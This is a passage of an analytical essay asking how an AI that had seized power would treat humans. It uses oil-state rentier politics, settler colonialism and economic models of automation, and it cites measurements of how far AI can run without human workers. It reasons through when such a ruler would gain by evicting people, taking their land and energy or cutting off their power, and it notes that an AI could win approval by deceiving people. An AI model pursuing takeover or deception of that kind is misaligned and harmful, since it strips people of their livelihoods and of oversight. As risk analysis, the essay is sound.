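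If the increase in activity had come only from people who paid, more than four in ten of them would have had to change their behaviour. It seems more likely that the collector's visits also affected some people who didn't pay, perhaps by showing them that the government could act. If so, a government could lose its citizens' attention just by leaving them alone. Ramírez-Arias (2026), in *Rentas extractivas y participación política*, reports a related pattern in Colombia, where income from oil and mining was associated with lower trust and turnout, although it may also have made elections more competitive.

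Both experiments support the claim that taxation makes people demand more from those who govern them. In Kananga, people did this by attending meetings that the government had agreed to hold and filling in forms that it had agreed to read. An AI ruler that no longer needed people's taxes would have little reason to hold such meetings or read such forms.

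## Whether oil states are a good comparison for an AI ruler

Most people who compare AI to oil worry about human governments and companies, not about an AI that has taken power. The rulers of oil states are human, need other humans to serve them and seldom have a use for their subjects' farmland, and an AI ruler could differ in all three ways.

### How the comparison entered the AI debate

Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine popularized the comparison with *The Intelligence Curse*, a 2025 essay series. They think governments and companies look after ordinary people because people bring in taxes and profits, and because they can threaten whoever is in charge by voting or rebelling. If AI can do people's jobs better and more cheaply, the first reason disappears. For example, a government that gains nothing from educated workers has less reason to pay for schools, even if parents still want a human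 to teach their children.

Drago and Laine expect such governments to live on taxes from AI companies, and they suggest watching budgets for early signs of this. In 2022 the average OECD government got 11.5 percent of its revenue from corporate taxes. By their figures, oil provides about 30 percent of Norway's revenue and 75 percent of Saudi Arabia's. They would say the intelligence curse has taken hold once ordinary countries' budgets look more like Norway's and Saudi Arabia's.

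They also expect it to be stronger than the resource curse, partly because oil can run out. The Baker Institute (2026) calls the Gulf monarchies' oil and gas revenue "volatile and finite", which gives those governments a reason to invest in other industries and the people who would work in them. A government funded by AI would not have that reason, because AI doesn't run out and keeps getting better.

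*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues more broadly that economies, cultures and states serve people fairly well partly because none of them can run without people. This protection is easy to overlook because we have never seen what happens without it. States need taxpayers, soldiers and officials, and the paper uses rentier states as an example of what happens when the need for taxpayers weakens. It also notes the opposite case, in which even autocrats have had to educate their workers, and this helped turn South Korea and Taiwan into democracies about two generations later.

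Neither work is about an AI ruler. Kulveit and colleagues set aside the danger of AIs escaping human control, and Drago and Laine expect humans to run the powerful organizations, at least for a while.

Writers on this question have also been careless with their examples. Drago and Laine point out that the Democratic Republic of Congo has minerals worth more than 24 trillion dollars, while an estimated 73.5 percent of its people lived on less than $2.15 a day in 2024. But a government earns nothing from minerals still in the ground, and the country has been through decades of war. *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026), which proposes taxing AI before governments lose interest in their citizens, claims that most people in Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in "abject poverty". This is hard to reconcile with Oman's record, described below. By contrast, Greenspun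 (2026) notes in *AI economy terminates as petrostate?* that Kuwait's rulers house and feed citizens whose work hardly matters to the economy, so he expects homes in San Francisco to keep much of their value even if machines produce everything.

### When the ruler is itself an AI

Drago and Laine give two reasons for a ruler to look after people: it gains from their work, and they can overrule it. The second doesn't apply to an AI ruler, because by definition people can't overrule it. Unless the AI cares about people for some other reason, whether it looks after them depends on what it gains from their work.

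The rich would lose their protection too. Drago and Laine fear a future in which a few people own the machines and the rest have almost nothing, but in that future the machines still produce what some humans want. Under an AI ruler, the former owners would be subjects like everyone else and would keep their property only as long as the AI had a reason to let them.

Kulveit and colleagues observe that even a totalitarian state needs people to staff its police and army. These people can refuse orders or stand aside during a coup, which limits how much the ruler can harm the part of the population they come from. Every oil state has had this restraint, so a ruler with robot soldiers may be more dangerous than even the worst of them.

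A ruler who needs soldiers can also end up treating everyone else worse, because he has to keep his officers content with money that could have paid for clinics. An AI wouldn't have to buy off officers, but the public would benefit from the savings only if the AI had some reason to spend money on them.

Fear of revolt makes oil rulers both repressive and generous, as the models of revolt showed, and a ruler with nothing to fear loses this reason to be either. Drago and Laine think automation would leave even human governments with little to fear, because surveillance would reveal most plots and cheap drones could defeat an armed uprising. A government that had made concessions under threat could then withdraw them.

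Oil is valuable because people in other countries drive to work and run factories. The ruler of Kuwait therefore depends heavily on human work, but most of it is done by people he doesn't rule. He also depends on other countries for cars, medicines and drilling equipment. An AI that ruled the whole world would have no other countries to sell to or buy from.

It would be much harder for an AI ruler to stop needing people than it was for Kuwait. An oil state needs only one valuable product, because it can import everything else. An AI ruler's machines would have to make everything it needs, including their own spare parts. Suppose machines produce 95 percent of the world's output, but people still repair the power grid. If those people all quit, the AI couldn't hire replacements from abroad, as the king of a small country could with his oil money, and without the grid it would lose most of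 the 95 percent as well.

Once machines could do everything, however, the subjects of a world ruler would be in a worse position than those of any oil king, because there would be no other country to help them. Citizens of an oil state can sometimes emigrate, and foreign governments can shelter them or refuse to trade with their ruler.

Some readers of Drago's original essay on the intelligence curse thought it left out ordinary human decency. One doubted that most legislators would kill a stranger for 400 dollars, even if the stranger paid no taxes and they were certain to get away with it. This is a fair objection to any theory in which rulers care only about revenue and power. But decency has limits. In 2021 the United States expanded a tax credit for families, which lifted an estimated 3.7 million children out of poverty. Congress let the expansion lapse, and child poverty rose sharply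 the next year.

Oil rulers also share many needs with their subjects. They breathe the same air and may want a good hospital nearby. Thompson's misaligned AI would not itself need clean air or hospitals. But revenge, ethnic hatred and pleasure in humiliating people have contributed to some of the worst things human rulers have done, and an AI might have none of these motives.

**Land and energy.** Oil wells take up little room, so we can learn little from oil states about what a ruler does when it wants its subjects' land. Kulveit and colleagues warn that AIs could outcompete people for land, energy and raw materials, leaving people unable to afford necessities even while the economy produced more than ever.

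### An oil field that needs constant improvement

One critic of Drago's original essay objected that AI is too unlike oil for its owner to live off the rent. An oil field keeps most of its value whatever its owner does, but an AI loses its value when a rival builds a better or cheaper one, so its owner has to put everything into staying ahead. The critic thought this would be even worse for ordinary people, because a desperate competitor would want the land under someone's potato field, which a comfortable rentier might ignore.

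Drago addressed a related objection, that AI might become a powerful actor with its own goals instead of a resource. He replied that he was comparing the incentives AI creates with those of the resource curse, not claiming that AI would literally behave like a resource. The same reply partly answers the point about rivals, because a government that spends all its AI revenue on building better AI still doesn't depend on its people's work for that revenue. But it leaves open where such a government would find money to spare for its people.

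*Compute Curse*, an essay that compares growth in computing power to an oil windfall, considers a similar objection, that countries discover oil whereas computing power comes from research and investment. The essay replies that growth in computing power seems normal for any civilization like ours. That may make it a windfall for humanity, but each company still has to pay for its own chips.

An AI ruler that had defeated all its rivals could stop competing, and would then resemble the owner of an oil field more than today's AI companies do. One that still had rivals would be more like the armed groups fighting over coltan mines, with little to spare for anyone who couldn't help it win. Until AIs can do all of the research and chip-making themselves, improving them requires skilled people, who would therefore have some bargaining power, though there may not be many of them.

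### Generous monarchies in the Gulf

The political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog introduced a study of welfare in oil states by comparing Oman with Equatorial Guinea. Between 1995 and 2014, both countries received a little over 8,000 dollars a year per person from natural resources. Both had been very poor in the 1970s, and each had kept the same autocrat since then. In Oman, deaths in early childhood fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010, one of the fastest declines in the world. In Equatorial Guinea, they fell only from 263 to 109. The president's small circle kept the oil money, and the country hardly had a functioning state apart from the security services.

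Neither ruler depended on taxing his people's work, so taxation can't explain the difference between them. Eibl and Hertog think an oil ruler normally enriches himself and a few supporters, but builds a welfare state when he faces a serious threat of revolt. Oman fits this well. When Sultan Qaboos took power in 1970, the country was fighting a left-wing rebellion in its southern province of Dhofar.

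The Gulf states' treatment of foreign workers makes the link between being useful and being treated well look even weaker. In Qatar and the United Arab Emirates, foreigners far outnumber citizens and do most of the work. Yet citizens receive secure jobs and free services, while many migrants have worked for low pay under rules that made it hard to change employers.

Competition probably explains much of this. The Gulf needs migrants, but it can easily replace any one of them. An AI could likewise depend on electricians and still pay them very little.

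The citizens' good fortune must have other causes. The best-supported one is that rulers spend money on citizens to prevent revolt, and this motive would be the first to disappear under an AI ruler. One reader of Drago's original essay argued that governments would find it harder to impoverish people who are used to comfort than to keep poor people poor. This may well be true of human governments, because people who lose something often protest, but an AI that could ignore protests wouldn't have this difficulty.

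Kinship may also explain the rulers' generosity. The ruling families share a religion and a history with their citizens, and are related to some of them by marriage or descent. But kinship can also limit a ruler's generosity to his own relatives, so it explains whom he favours better than how much he spends. An AI has no relatives, and the closest substitute would be a concern for people that its makers had managed to give it. The AI ruler in Thompson's model has no such concern.

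A third explanation is legitimacy, the belief among subjects that their ruler has a right to rule. *Algorithmic A-Legality* (2025) says that governments without real elections rely on economic growth to justify their power, so failing to deliver it is dangerous for them. It warns that AI could make this harder by leaving them with many redundant and resentful citizens.

Legitimacy is useful to a king because people who accept his rule mostly obey without force. If that is its only use, an AI with enough robots to enforce its orders has little need for it. A king may also enjoy being loved. An AI might conceivably want this too if its makers had trained it to win people's approval, but it could get that approval by deceiving people instead of helping them.

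Mahroum (2019) argued that Arab societies are better suited to an age of automation than Western ones because people there value leisure more and the social contract depends less on industrial work. Even if he is right, these traits would help people live well without jobs once somebody provided for them, but an AI ruler would still need a reason to do so.

### Norway's older institutions

Norway is the usual example of a country that found oil and avoided the curse. Its oil fund holds more than 1.7 trillion dollars, or over 300,000 dollars per inhabitant. The Norwegian economist Steinar Holden, who has advised its finance ministry, doubts that other countries can easily copy it. When Norway discovered oil, it had been a stable democracy since independence in 1905, with honest officials, working courts and newspapers that watched the government closely. Tania Masi and Roberto Ricciuti found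 in a 2019 study that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but those that were already fairly democratic did not.

Drago and Laine conclude that good institutions can break the curse if they exist before the money arrives. A critic of the essays replied that Norway and Congo differ in too many other ways for the contrast to prove this.

Norway's example is also weak because, by Drago and Laine's own figure, about 70 percent of its government's revenue comes from something other than oil. Frankel (2026), in *Is the US Falling Victim to the Resource Curse?*, includes Norway among the countries whose experience contradicts the idea that oil and gas must crowd out manufacturing. Norwegian governments have therefore always had a productive workforce to tax. The country shows that strong institutions can survive a lot of oil money, but not that they would survive if nobody's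 work had economic value.

Kulveit and colleagues argue that if people lived on wealth that the state collected from AI and handed out, they would depend on a state that no longer depended on them. They might keep their votes, but they would have lost much of what deters the state from taking those votes away.

An AI ruler would be harder to restrain, because institutions work only if someone can enforce them. Norway's courts can restrain a minister because the police and other officials obey the courts. Similar rules could restrain an AI ruler only if its makers had built them into it before it took power, or if other AIs were able and willing to enforce them. Norway's example therefore supports Mohseni's advice to seek binding commitments early, but humans have never had to make a commitment that would bind a ruler nobody could overrule.

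### Colonies that wanted land

European settlers in Australia and North America may be a better comparison than an oil king for an AI ruler that wants land to build on. An oil king doesn't need his subjects' work or want their land, while the settlers often had little need for native people's work but wanted their land very much.

The Australian historian Patrick Wolfe argued in *Settler colonialism and the elimination of the native* (2006) that settlers eliminated native peoples mainly to gain access to territory, and used race to justify it. In his account, native people were in the way simply by staying at home. He called settler colonialism "inherently eliminatory but not invariably genocidal", because settlers could also remove native people by driving them out, confining them to reserves or absorbing them into settler society. An article published by E-International Relations uses Wolfe's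 work to contrast this with colonies that depended on native labour, and therefore on keeping the colonized society in existence so that they could exploit it.

Comparing different colonies has the same weakness as comparing Norway with Congo, because the colonizers also differed. But Wolfe observed in an interview with The Pinky Show that settlers in North America both took native land and enslaved Africans. The same settlers wanted land from one group and labour from the other, so differences between colonizers can't explain why they treated the two groups differently.

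Their rules of descent closely matched these interests. In his 2006 article, Wolfe noted that American law and custom counted the children of enslaved women as slaves, which made their owners richer, and later counted people with any African ancestry as black. But mixed ancestry tended to weaken a Native American's claim to be native, which left fewer people with claims to land. This fits the model in which a ruler gains by evicting people once the land is worth more to him without them.

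A ruler who wants people's labour may still abuse or kill them, as happened under slavery and in the Congo Free State. King Leopold II of Belgium ruled that state from 1885 to 1908, and his income from rubber depended entirely on Congolese workers. Yet his agents, who earned bonuses for the rubber they delivered, took hostages and killed people to meet their quotas, and a great many Congolese died. Leopold was closer to a roving bandit than to Olson's patient ruler, although he held the territory for more than twenty years.

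The comparison with settlers also exaggerates the effects of a ruler's interest in land. In Australia, unfamiliar diseases such as smallpox killed more native people than deliberate violence did, and they would have killed many even if the newcomers had wanted only to trade. The argument about an AI's incentives includes no equivalent of these diseases, though an AI could do comparable damage by accident, for example through pollution.

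Some people reject colonial comparisons altogether, arguing that AI has no drive to acquire resources and does nothing until someone prompts it. This is a reason to doubt that an AI would ever seize power, but it doesn't help us predict how an AI with its own goals would treat people after seizing power.

Settlers were human, which helped some native peoples in the long run. The descendants of those peoples could appeal to the courts, voters and consciences of the societies that had displaced them. Kulveit and colleagues note that many Indigenous cultures in North America are in some ways more vibrant than ever, with new tools for making and sharing traditional art, although they have little influence on the states around them. An AI ruler might not have a conscience to appeal to. It also couldn't absorb people into its own population as settlers did, so it would lack one of the less deadly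 ways of removing them from the land.

Settlers wanted native land largely for the same reason native people did, to grow food and raise families on it. An AI doesn't eat, so it might prefer deserts for its solar panels and cold places for its computers, and leave good farmland alone as long as it had enough desert and cold land.

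## Economic models of when human work stops paying for its upkeep

An AI ruler gains by supporting people only if their work is worth more than their upkeep. Growth economists have modelled how the value of human work changes as machines take over more of it. Most models describe markets in which humans own the machines and employers pay wages. An AI ruler wouldn't have to pay anyone, but the models still suggest how much a worker would be worth to the ruler, because in a competitive market the wage equals what one more worker adds to output.

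### Something to trade

People who are worse than machines at everything can still have something to trade. The reason is comparative advantage, an idea from the economist David Ricardo. Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies the dangers of advanced AI, explains it with two imaginary countries in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight* (2024). Freedonia needs 6 hours of work to make 10 hot dogs and 4 hours to make 15 buns. Sylvania needs 10 hours for either batch. If each country makes 30 hot dogs and 30 buns for itself, Freedonia works 26 hours and Sylvania works 50. If Freedonia instead makes all the buns and trades 30 of them for 15 of Sylvania's hot dogs, each country gets the same food, but Freedonia works 25 hours and Sylvania works 45. Both save time because Sylvania, though slower at making both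 foods, is less far behind at hot dogs.

*Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*, by the economics writer Noah Smith (2024), applies this idea to AI. Suppose some computing power can do either 1,000 dollars' worth of medical work or 2,000 dollars' worth of electrical engineering. A human doctor can do only 200 dollars' worth of medical work in an hour. The AI is the better doctor, but each appointment uses computing power that would have earned twice as much in engineering, so it makes sense to leave the appointment to the human. Smith argues that this holds however cheap AI becomes, because a richer society keeps finding more valuable things for AI to do.

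Many readers thought Smith was promising that everyone would keep a good job. When he reposted the essay in 2026, he stressed that he had only called this possible. That outcome requires a limit on AI that doesn't also limit people, such as a shortage of chips. A shortage of energy wouldn't work, because people need energy too. If the owners of AI could turn any amount of energy into more AI, they might bid up the price of energy until other people couldn't afford fuel or food. Smith mentions a famine in India in the late 1800s that killed millions and that cash-crop farming probably made worse.

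Smith expects governments to stop this from happening to everyone. He also doubts that energy will be the main limit on AI, because chip factories are so expensive and their cost doubles about every four years. No government could restrain an AI ruler, so people would lose the protection Smith expects. The limit set by chip factories may also be temporary. Korinek and Suh (2024) point out in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* that an economy can make more chips and chip factories, unlike land or minerals.

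Yudkowsky objects that comparative advantage only shows how best to use workers who will exist anyway. It doesn't show whether the land and energy that support them would produce more in some other use. The horses that motor vehicles replaced could still pull carts, but their work wasn't always worth the hay they ate. He calculates that Earth receives about one part in 2.2 billion of the Sun's light, and compares this to 77 dollars of the businessman Bernard Arnault's 170 billion. Arnault could easily spare 77 dollars, but he wouldn't pay that much for a biscuit he could buy more cheaply elsewhere. Similarly, a superintelligence that could make better use of Earth's sunlight would gain nothing by letting people keep it in return for their work.

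Smith and Yudkowsky agree that, in theory, people can lose everything if they need resources that machines use more profitably. They disagree about whether AI would ever want enough energy and land for this to happen, which depends on its goals and on how easily it can build more of itself.

### What it would cost to replace a worker

In *We Won't be Missed* (2025), the Yale economist Pascual Restrepo models an economy with artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he defines as the ability to do every kind of useful work, given enough computing power. This includes physical work, which computers do by controlling machines. He assumes that computing power grows without limit. Restrepo discloses that he sits on an advisory council of the AI company Anthropic.

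Some work is a bottleneck: if the economy is to keep growing, either more and more of this work must be done, by people or machines, or its price must rise without limit. Restrepo's examples include producing energy, maintaining infrastructure, delivering goods and advancing science. He calls other work supplementary, because the economy can outgrow it. This may include hospitality, crafts, customer support and the work of economists.

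He proves that machines eventually take part in all the bottleneck work. They can't leave some of it entirely to people, as comparative advantage might suggest, because the number of people in the model is fixed. If people alone repaired power lines, for example, the economy would soon have far more of everything else than its power lines could support. Machines therefore have to repair power lines too, though people may go on working beside them.

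A worker is then worth the computing power she saves. In Smith's example, a human appointment is worth a fifth as much as an AI appointment, so replacing it takes a fifth of the computing power that an AI appointment uses. That computing power could have earned 400 dollars in engineering, and nobody would give up 400 dollars to replace 200 dollars' worth of work. But if better software let the AI do the same medical work with a hundredth of the computing power, replacing the doctor's hour would cost only 4 dollars, and no employer would pay her more than that. Smith could reply that computing power will find ever more valuable uses, but its value in engineering would have to rise fiftyfold before her hour was worth 200 dollars again.

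If all work is a bottleneck, Restrepo's model eventually reduces to a short formula for total output:

A × (Q + H)

Q is the computing power of all the machines, H is the computing power it would take to replace all the workers, and A is what each unit of computing power produces. Workers receive A × H, so their fraction of total income, the labour share, is H/(Q + H). Since Q grows and H doesn't, the labour share falls towards zero even though wages stop falling.

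Restrepo roughly estimates that a human brain performs between 10¹⁶ and 10¹⁸ operations per second and that all the world's computers together can perform about 10²¹. By that measure, the computers match between 1,000 and 100,000 brains. If their capacity doubled every year, they would take about 16 to 23 years to match 8 billion brains, and the labour share could still be as high as one half at that point. But software may not need to imitate a whole brain to do someone's job, in which case replacing human work would take much less computing power and the labour share would fall sooner.

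Fortune (2026) drew a more comforting message from the paper, that most jobs aren't important enough to be worth automating. Restrepo does think machines may never take over some supplementary work, because so many people are available to do it at such low wages that computing power is more useful elsewhere. This would be little comfort under an AI ruler. A waiter's work is valuable because customers want dinner, and an AI that wanted only paperclips would have no use for that work unless the dinner fed a worker it needed.

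In an earlier draft, Restrepo proved that total wages would end up higher than before AGI. People could always set up a community without AI and earn their old wages there, so the wider economy has to pay them at least as much. He notes that the proof fails if AI uses up a finite resource that people also need. It also fails if an AI ruler won't let people set up such a community, or takes the land they would need.

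### When wages fall below upkeep

Suppose machines can do a worker's eight-hour day of work for $80, this cost halves every year, and her upkeep is $3 a day. No employer will pay her more than the machines cost, so the most she can earn falls to $40 a day after one year and $2.50 after five. It drops below her upkeep after about 4.7 years. From then on, an AI ruler would save money by replacing her and no longer paying for her upkeep.

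If the cost halves every two years instead, this takes about nine and a half years. If her upkeep is 30 dollars a day, it takes less than a year and a half.

Costs can't halve forever. An Econlib article argues that chips are approaching a physical limit, since their transistor gates are about 48 nanometres apart and no gate can be narrower than a carbon atom, at 0.34 nanometres. It concludes that chips can become only about 140 times denser. But cutting the cost from 80 dollars to 3 requires only a 27-fold improvement, and software can lower the cost too. The article also argues that demand for computing power will grow faster than its cost falls, which is close to Smith's point.

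A better objection is that upkeep shouldn't stay at 3 dollars, because machines that do all work at half the cost also grow food and build houses at half the cost. In Restrepo's model, if every task takes half as much computing power, each unit produces twice as much, and a day of human work buys as many goods as before. Dollar wages would fall, but prices would fall equally fast. A worker's pay drops below her upkeep only if something she needs doesn't get cheaper along with her work.

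In one version of their model, Korinek and Suh add a resource that nobody can make more of, such as land or minerals, and in their illustration its owners receive 10 percent of all income. Suppose that machines can do every task and, to use invented starting figures, that a worker earns 100 a day and the land she needs to live on rents for 1 a day. Their formulas then determine how her wage and rent change as machines multiply.

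| Growth in the total number of machines and workers | Daily wage | Daily rent of the land one person needs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 100 | 1 |
| 10-fold | 79 | 8 |
| 100-fold | 63 | 63 |
| 1,000-fold | 50 | 501 |

Wages fall by only half in the last row, but the worker can no longer afford a place to live. Better technology doesn't delay this, because it raises the wage and the rent in the same proportion. An AI ruler that owned the land wouldn't charge rent, but the rent shows what the land would earn with machines on it, and the ruler would weigh that when deciding whether to evict people.

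Growth might stop before land becomes that expensive. In Korinek and Suh's model, people stop building machines once another machine barely repays its cost. People could also live on less land.

The same comparison works for energy. Yudkowsky notes that the human body runs on about 100 watts, or 2.4 kilowatt-hours a day. A machine that did a day's work in eight hours on less than 300 watts would use less energy than the worker's own body. This comparison understates the energy needed to support the worker, because it leaves out farming, heating homes and transporting food.

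### When every task depends on the others

Korinek and Suh also study the period before machines can do everything. They divide work into small tasks and rank them by how much computing power they require. Machines can do the tasks below a certain threshold, which rises over time, and only people can do the rest. The tasks are complements, so doing more of one is not much use without more of the others.

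At first, automation raises wages because machines do more of the easy tasks, which makes the work that still needs people more valuable. Later, workers crowd into fewer and fewer tasks until there are more than enough people for them. Some then have to do tasks that machines can also do, and everyone's wage falls to what a machine earns for the same work. In one calculation, which assumes ten times as much machinery as labour, wages drop by about 85 percent as the share of tasks machines can do rises from 83 to 91 percent.

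They also simulated several futures. If machines learn all tasks within 20 years, wages rise slightly and then collapse before automation is complete. If machines need only five years, wages collapse after about three. In a third simulation, machines quickly learn many tasks but some harder ones remain. Wages collapse and then recover from about the ninth year, because machines have become so plentiful that human work is scarce again. In the last simulation, enough tasks always remain for wages to keep rising.

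Korinek and Suh chose the speed of automation in their simulations, so the results are not forecasts. They show that wages need not fall steadily and can recover if machines never become able to do some work. When land or minerals are added to the model, however, wages always fall to what machines earn as automation approaches completion, even if a few tasks always remain for people.

A government could keep wages up by slowing automation or by reserving some jobs, such as priest and judge, for humans. Korinek and Suh find that slowing automation reduces output only a little at first, but that the economy eventually gives up almost all of the output it could have had. An AI ruler that wanted more output would have no reason to accept that loss.

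### What an AI would lose without people

Low wages don't prove that an AI could do without people. The amount it would lose if they vanished, the labour share, and the value of what people produce are easy to confuse, but they can move in different directions.

The labour share can fall while human work becomes more valuable. As Autor and Kausik (2026) note in *Resolving the automation paradox*, the average wage equals the labour share multiplied by output per worker. If the share falls from 60 to 50 percent while output per worker rises from 100 to 140, the average wage rises from 60 to 70. In the United States, the labour share fell from about 68 percent in 1987 to 58 percent in 2019. Autor and Kausik estimate that its decline accounted for about 16 percent of real wage growth between 1954 and 2019, and that a lower share would raise average wages in all twelve industrialized countries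 they studied.

The 16 percent figure is less certain than the principle. It depends on one type of formula for how capital and labour produce output, and with that formula the estimated benefit of a lower share changes with the units used to measure capital. Autor and Kausik also assume competitive markets. If the share falls because powerful companies can pay people less, wages fall too.

How much an AI would lose without people depends on whether machines replace human work or need it. Suppose first that people and machines are substitutes, so total output is the sum of what each produces. If people produce 20 units, the AI loses 20 units when they vanish. That is half of all output if machines also produce 20, a tenth if they produce 180, and 2 percent if they produce 980. As machines produce more, the loss becomes too small a share of output to matter.

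The result is very different if people and machines are complements. Imagine an economy with 100 tasks that needs an equal amount of work on each, as a car needs a chassis for every engine. It has 20 people and 980 machines, and each person or machine can do one unit of work a day. People can do any task, but machines can do only the automated ones. Output is 100 times the amount of work done on the task that gets the least. This is Korinek and Suh's model in its strictest form, with numbers chosen for easy arithmetic.

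| Tasks machines can do | Output | Labour share | Total wages | Output lost if people vanish |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 20 | 100% | 20 | 20 |
| 50 | 40 | 100% | 40 | 40 |
| 97 | 667 | 100% | 667 | 667 |
| 99 | 1,000 | 2% | 20 | 1,000 |
| 100 | 1,000 | 2% | 20 | 20 |

When machines can do 99 tasks, wages have already collapsed and the labour share is very low, but output would still fall to zero without people because nobody could do the last task. Once machines learn that task, the AI would lose only 2 percent of output if people vanished. In Mohseni's terms, its independence jumps from 0 to 0.98. Output, wages and the labour share stay exactly the same, so nobody could tell from those figures alone that the AI had stopped needing people.

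Growiec and Prettner (2026) describe the same change in *The Economics of p(doom)*. Once machines can do all the essential tasks, people stop being complements to machines and become substitutes for them. They can then find work only while they are cheaper than the machines, and Growiec and Prettner expect them to lose that competition eventually.

Even before this happens, once 99 tasks are automated, the AI needs only 10 of the 20 people for the last task, and the others just help the machines. Losing 10 people would reduce output by about 1 percent, but losing one more would reduce it by about another 9 percent. The AI therefore has a strong reason to keep 10 people alive and almost no reason to keep the rest alive, unless they support the 10 or might replace them.

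The last step would be less abrupt if machines could do the final task badly before they could do it well. Suppose it takes 50 machines to match one person at that task. If people vanished, output would then fall by 34 percent instead of 100 percent. With ten times as many machines, it would fall by about 9 percent, and with a hundred times as many, about 1 percent. The AI's potential loss shrinks gradually as it builds more machines, as in Restrepo's formula.

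Restrepo's draft makes a similar distinction about wages. They adjust gradually if a shortage of computing power is what delays automation, but they can drop suddenly if computing power is plentiful and someone discovers how to automate a task. He ends by suggesting that if half the population stopped working in an economy with AGI, no one would notice. That may be true once machines can do everything, but shortly before then, losing a few essential workers could stop the whole economy.

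An AI might also survive a temporary loss of output. Suppose it could learn the last task in two years without human help, and its machines would still work when it restarted them. It would lose two years of output, after which output would return to nearly its earlier level. For an AI with a patience of 0.95 per year, two years of steady output are worth only about 10 percent of all its expected future output. If the land and energy that people used could raise its later output by more than about 11 percent, it would gain by taking them now instead of waiting until it had learned the task. But it could lose everything if the power grid failed beyond repair during those two years.

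## Measurements and forecasts of how fast machines replace human inputs

An AI ruler could do without people only once machines could do every job that keeps its computers running. In *Self-sufficient AI*, Cotra (2026), who works at METR, an institute that measures what AI systems can do, proposes testing whether AIs could keep making copies of themselves indefinitely if every human suddenly died. They would have to repair power lines just to stay switched on. To grow, they would also have to mine high-purity quartz, turn it into silicon wafers, etch chips onto the wafers, and put up buildings and power stations. Cotra thinks today's systems would clearly fail this test.

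In her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, she proposes measuring each industry by how much its output would fall if no human could work in it. Independence is one minus this fall, so a fall of 100 percent means an independence of 0, and a fall of 25 percent means 0.75. She thinks output would still fall by 100 percent in every major industry. Combine harvesters do most of the heavy work on a modern farm, but without people to operate them they would stand idle and everyone would starve.

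### Research and software

The replacement of human work has probably gone furthest in AI research itself. In September 2026 Anthropic, which makes the AI system Claude, published an index of how much of its own research Claude does. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, the index uses a scale from 0 to 5 developed by the research group Epoch AI. At level 3, the AI does large parts of a task under close direction. At level 4, which Anthropic calls "leads", it does most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. At level 5, it would find a problem, solve it and put the solution to use with nobody involved. Claude led 26 percent of the work in August, up from less than 1 percent in February. More than 90 percent of the work was at level 3 or above, and none was at level 5.

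Anthropic compiled these figures from its own records, including staff Slack messages, so they are a self-assessment. Ghaffary, in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, reports that Anthropic plans to let outside evaluators work inside the company with access comparable to employees'. Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* divides a laboratory's research into more than sixty tasks and rates each from 0 to 5. This approach could make different companies' figures easier to compare, although the ratings are also Epoch's own judgments.

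AI can lead a large share of the work without making research much faster. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reports that in August Anthropic thought AI had made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast. One reason is that people still review what Claude writes, and that review has become the slowest step, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*.

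Much of what people still contribute is judgment. In Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (SWE is software engineering), Ryan Greenblatt describes setting AI agents to work on two very large software projects in early 2026. He estimates that they did 3 to 12 months' worth of useful work, because they could write tests and keep correcting the code until it passed. When he asked them to improve an AI method that people had already optimized well, they made between a few days' and a little over a week's progress, mostly because they were bad at finding good ideas and deciding which to pursue. These are one researcher's estimates, and he doesn't name the tasks.

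Greenblatt's results also suggest how to read scores on research benchmarks. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* cites CORE-Bench, a test in which an AI receives the code and data behind a published paper and must reproduce its results. AI systems succeeded about 20 percent of the time in 2024 and had nearly mastered the test fifteen months later. But they didn't have to choose the question or design the study, because somebody else had already done both.

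Cotra thinks that if every human researcher left, today's agents would get stuck within weeks, though she wouldn't be totally shocked to be wrong. If she is right, AI research still has about zero independence from human researchers, even at a company where Claude leads a quarter of the research.

### Chips, power and repairs

Physical inputs have no index like Anthropic's. *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?* is a debate between Cotra and Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who has written about robots and self-driving cars for years. They disagree about nearly everything, but both think people still do a great deal of the physical work. Cotra would like someone to map the whole chain and record which steps people do and which robots do. She guesses that today's AI systems depend on tens of millions of people.

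| Input | What machines do now | What still needs people |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Research and software | Most coding, and a growing share of whole tasks | Choosing ideas, reviewing, supervising |
| Chips and the machines that make them | Most routine steps inside a chip factory | Adjusting and fixing the machines |
| Electricity | Control of plants and grids in normal running | Building power stations, repairing lines |
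| Construction | Heavy lifting and digging, with operators | Nearly every step, including fitting out |
| Mining | Digging and hauling, some of it driverless | Maintenance, and whatever goes wrong on site |
| Transport | Driverless taxis in some cities, small delivery robots | Most driving, loading and unloading |
| Repair | Detecting some faults | Nearly all the repairs themselves |

Lee's strongest example is chips. If everyone in the semiconductor industry disappeared but left their machines and textbooks behind, he thinks the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories, because thousands of people in Taiwan know things that nobody has written down, such as which settings keep a particular machine working. Cotra replies that companies will train AI on this knowledge because it is profitable, and that a capable enough AI could relearn the rest by trial and error. The engineers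 in Lee's example also vanish without notice, whereas an AI ruler could make them train their replacements before dispensing with them.

Shortages slow the replacement of human workers. Greenblatt sees signs that producers can't keep up with demand for the memory chips that AI needs, including high-bandwidth memory, a fast kind that sits beside the processor. He expects the growth of computing power to begin slowing within about three years, as factories or investors reach their limits. In 2025, buyers of large gas turbines for power stations were already waiting years for delivery. A shortage of electricity can keep workers necessary for longer by delaying the machines that would replace them. But it can also give an AI ruler a stronger reason to cut off power to everyone else, because the electricity used in their homes becomes more valuable to the ruler.

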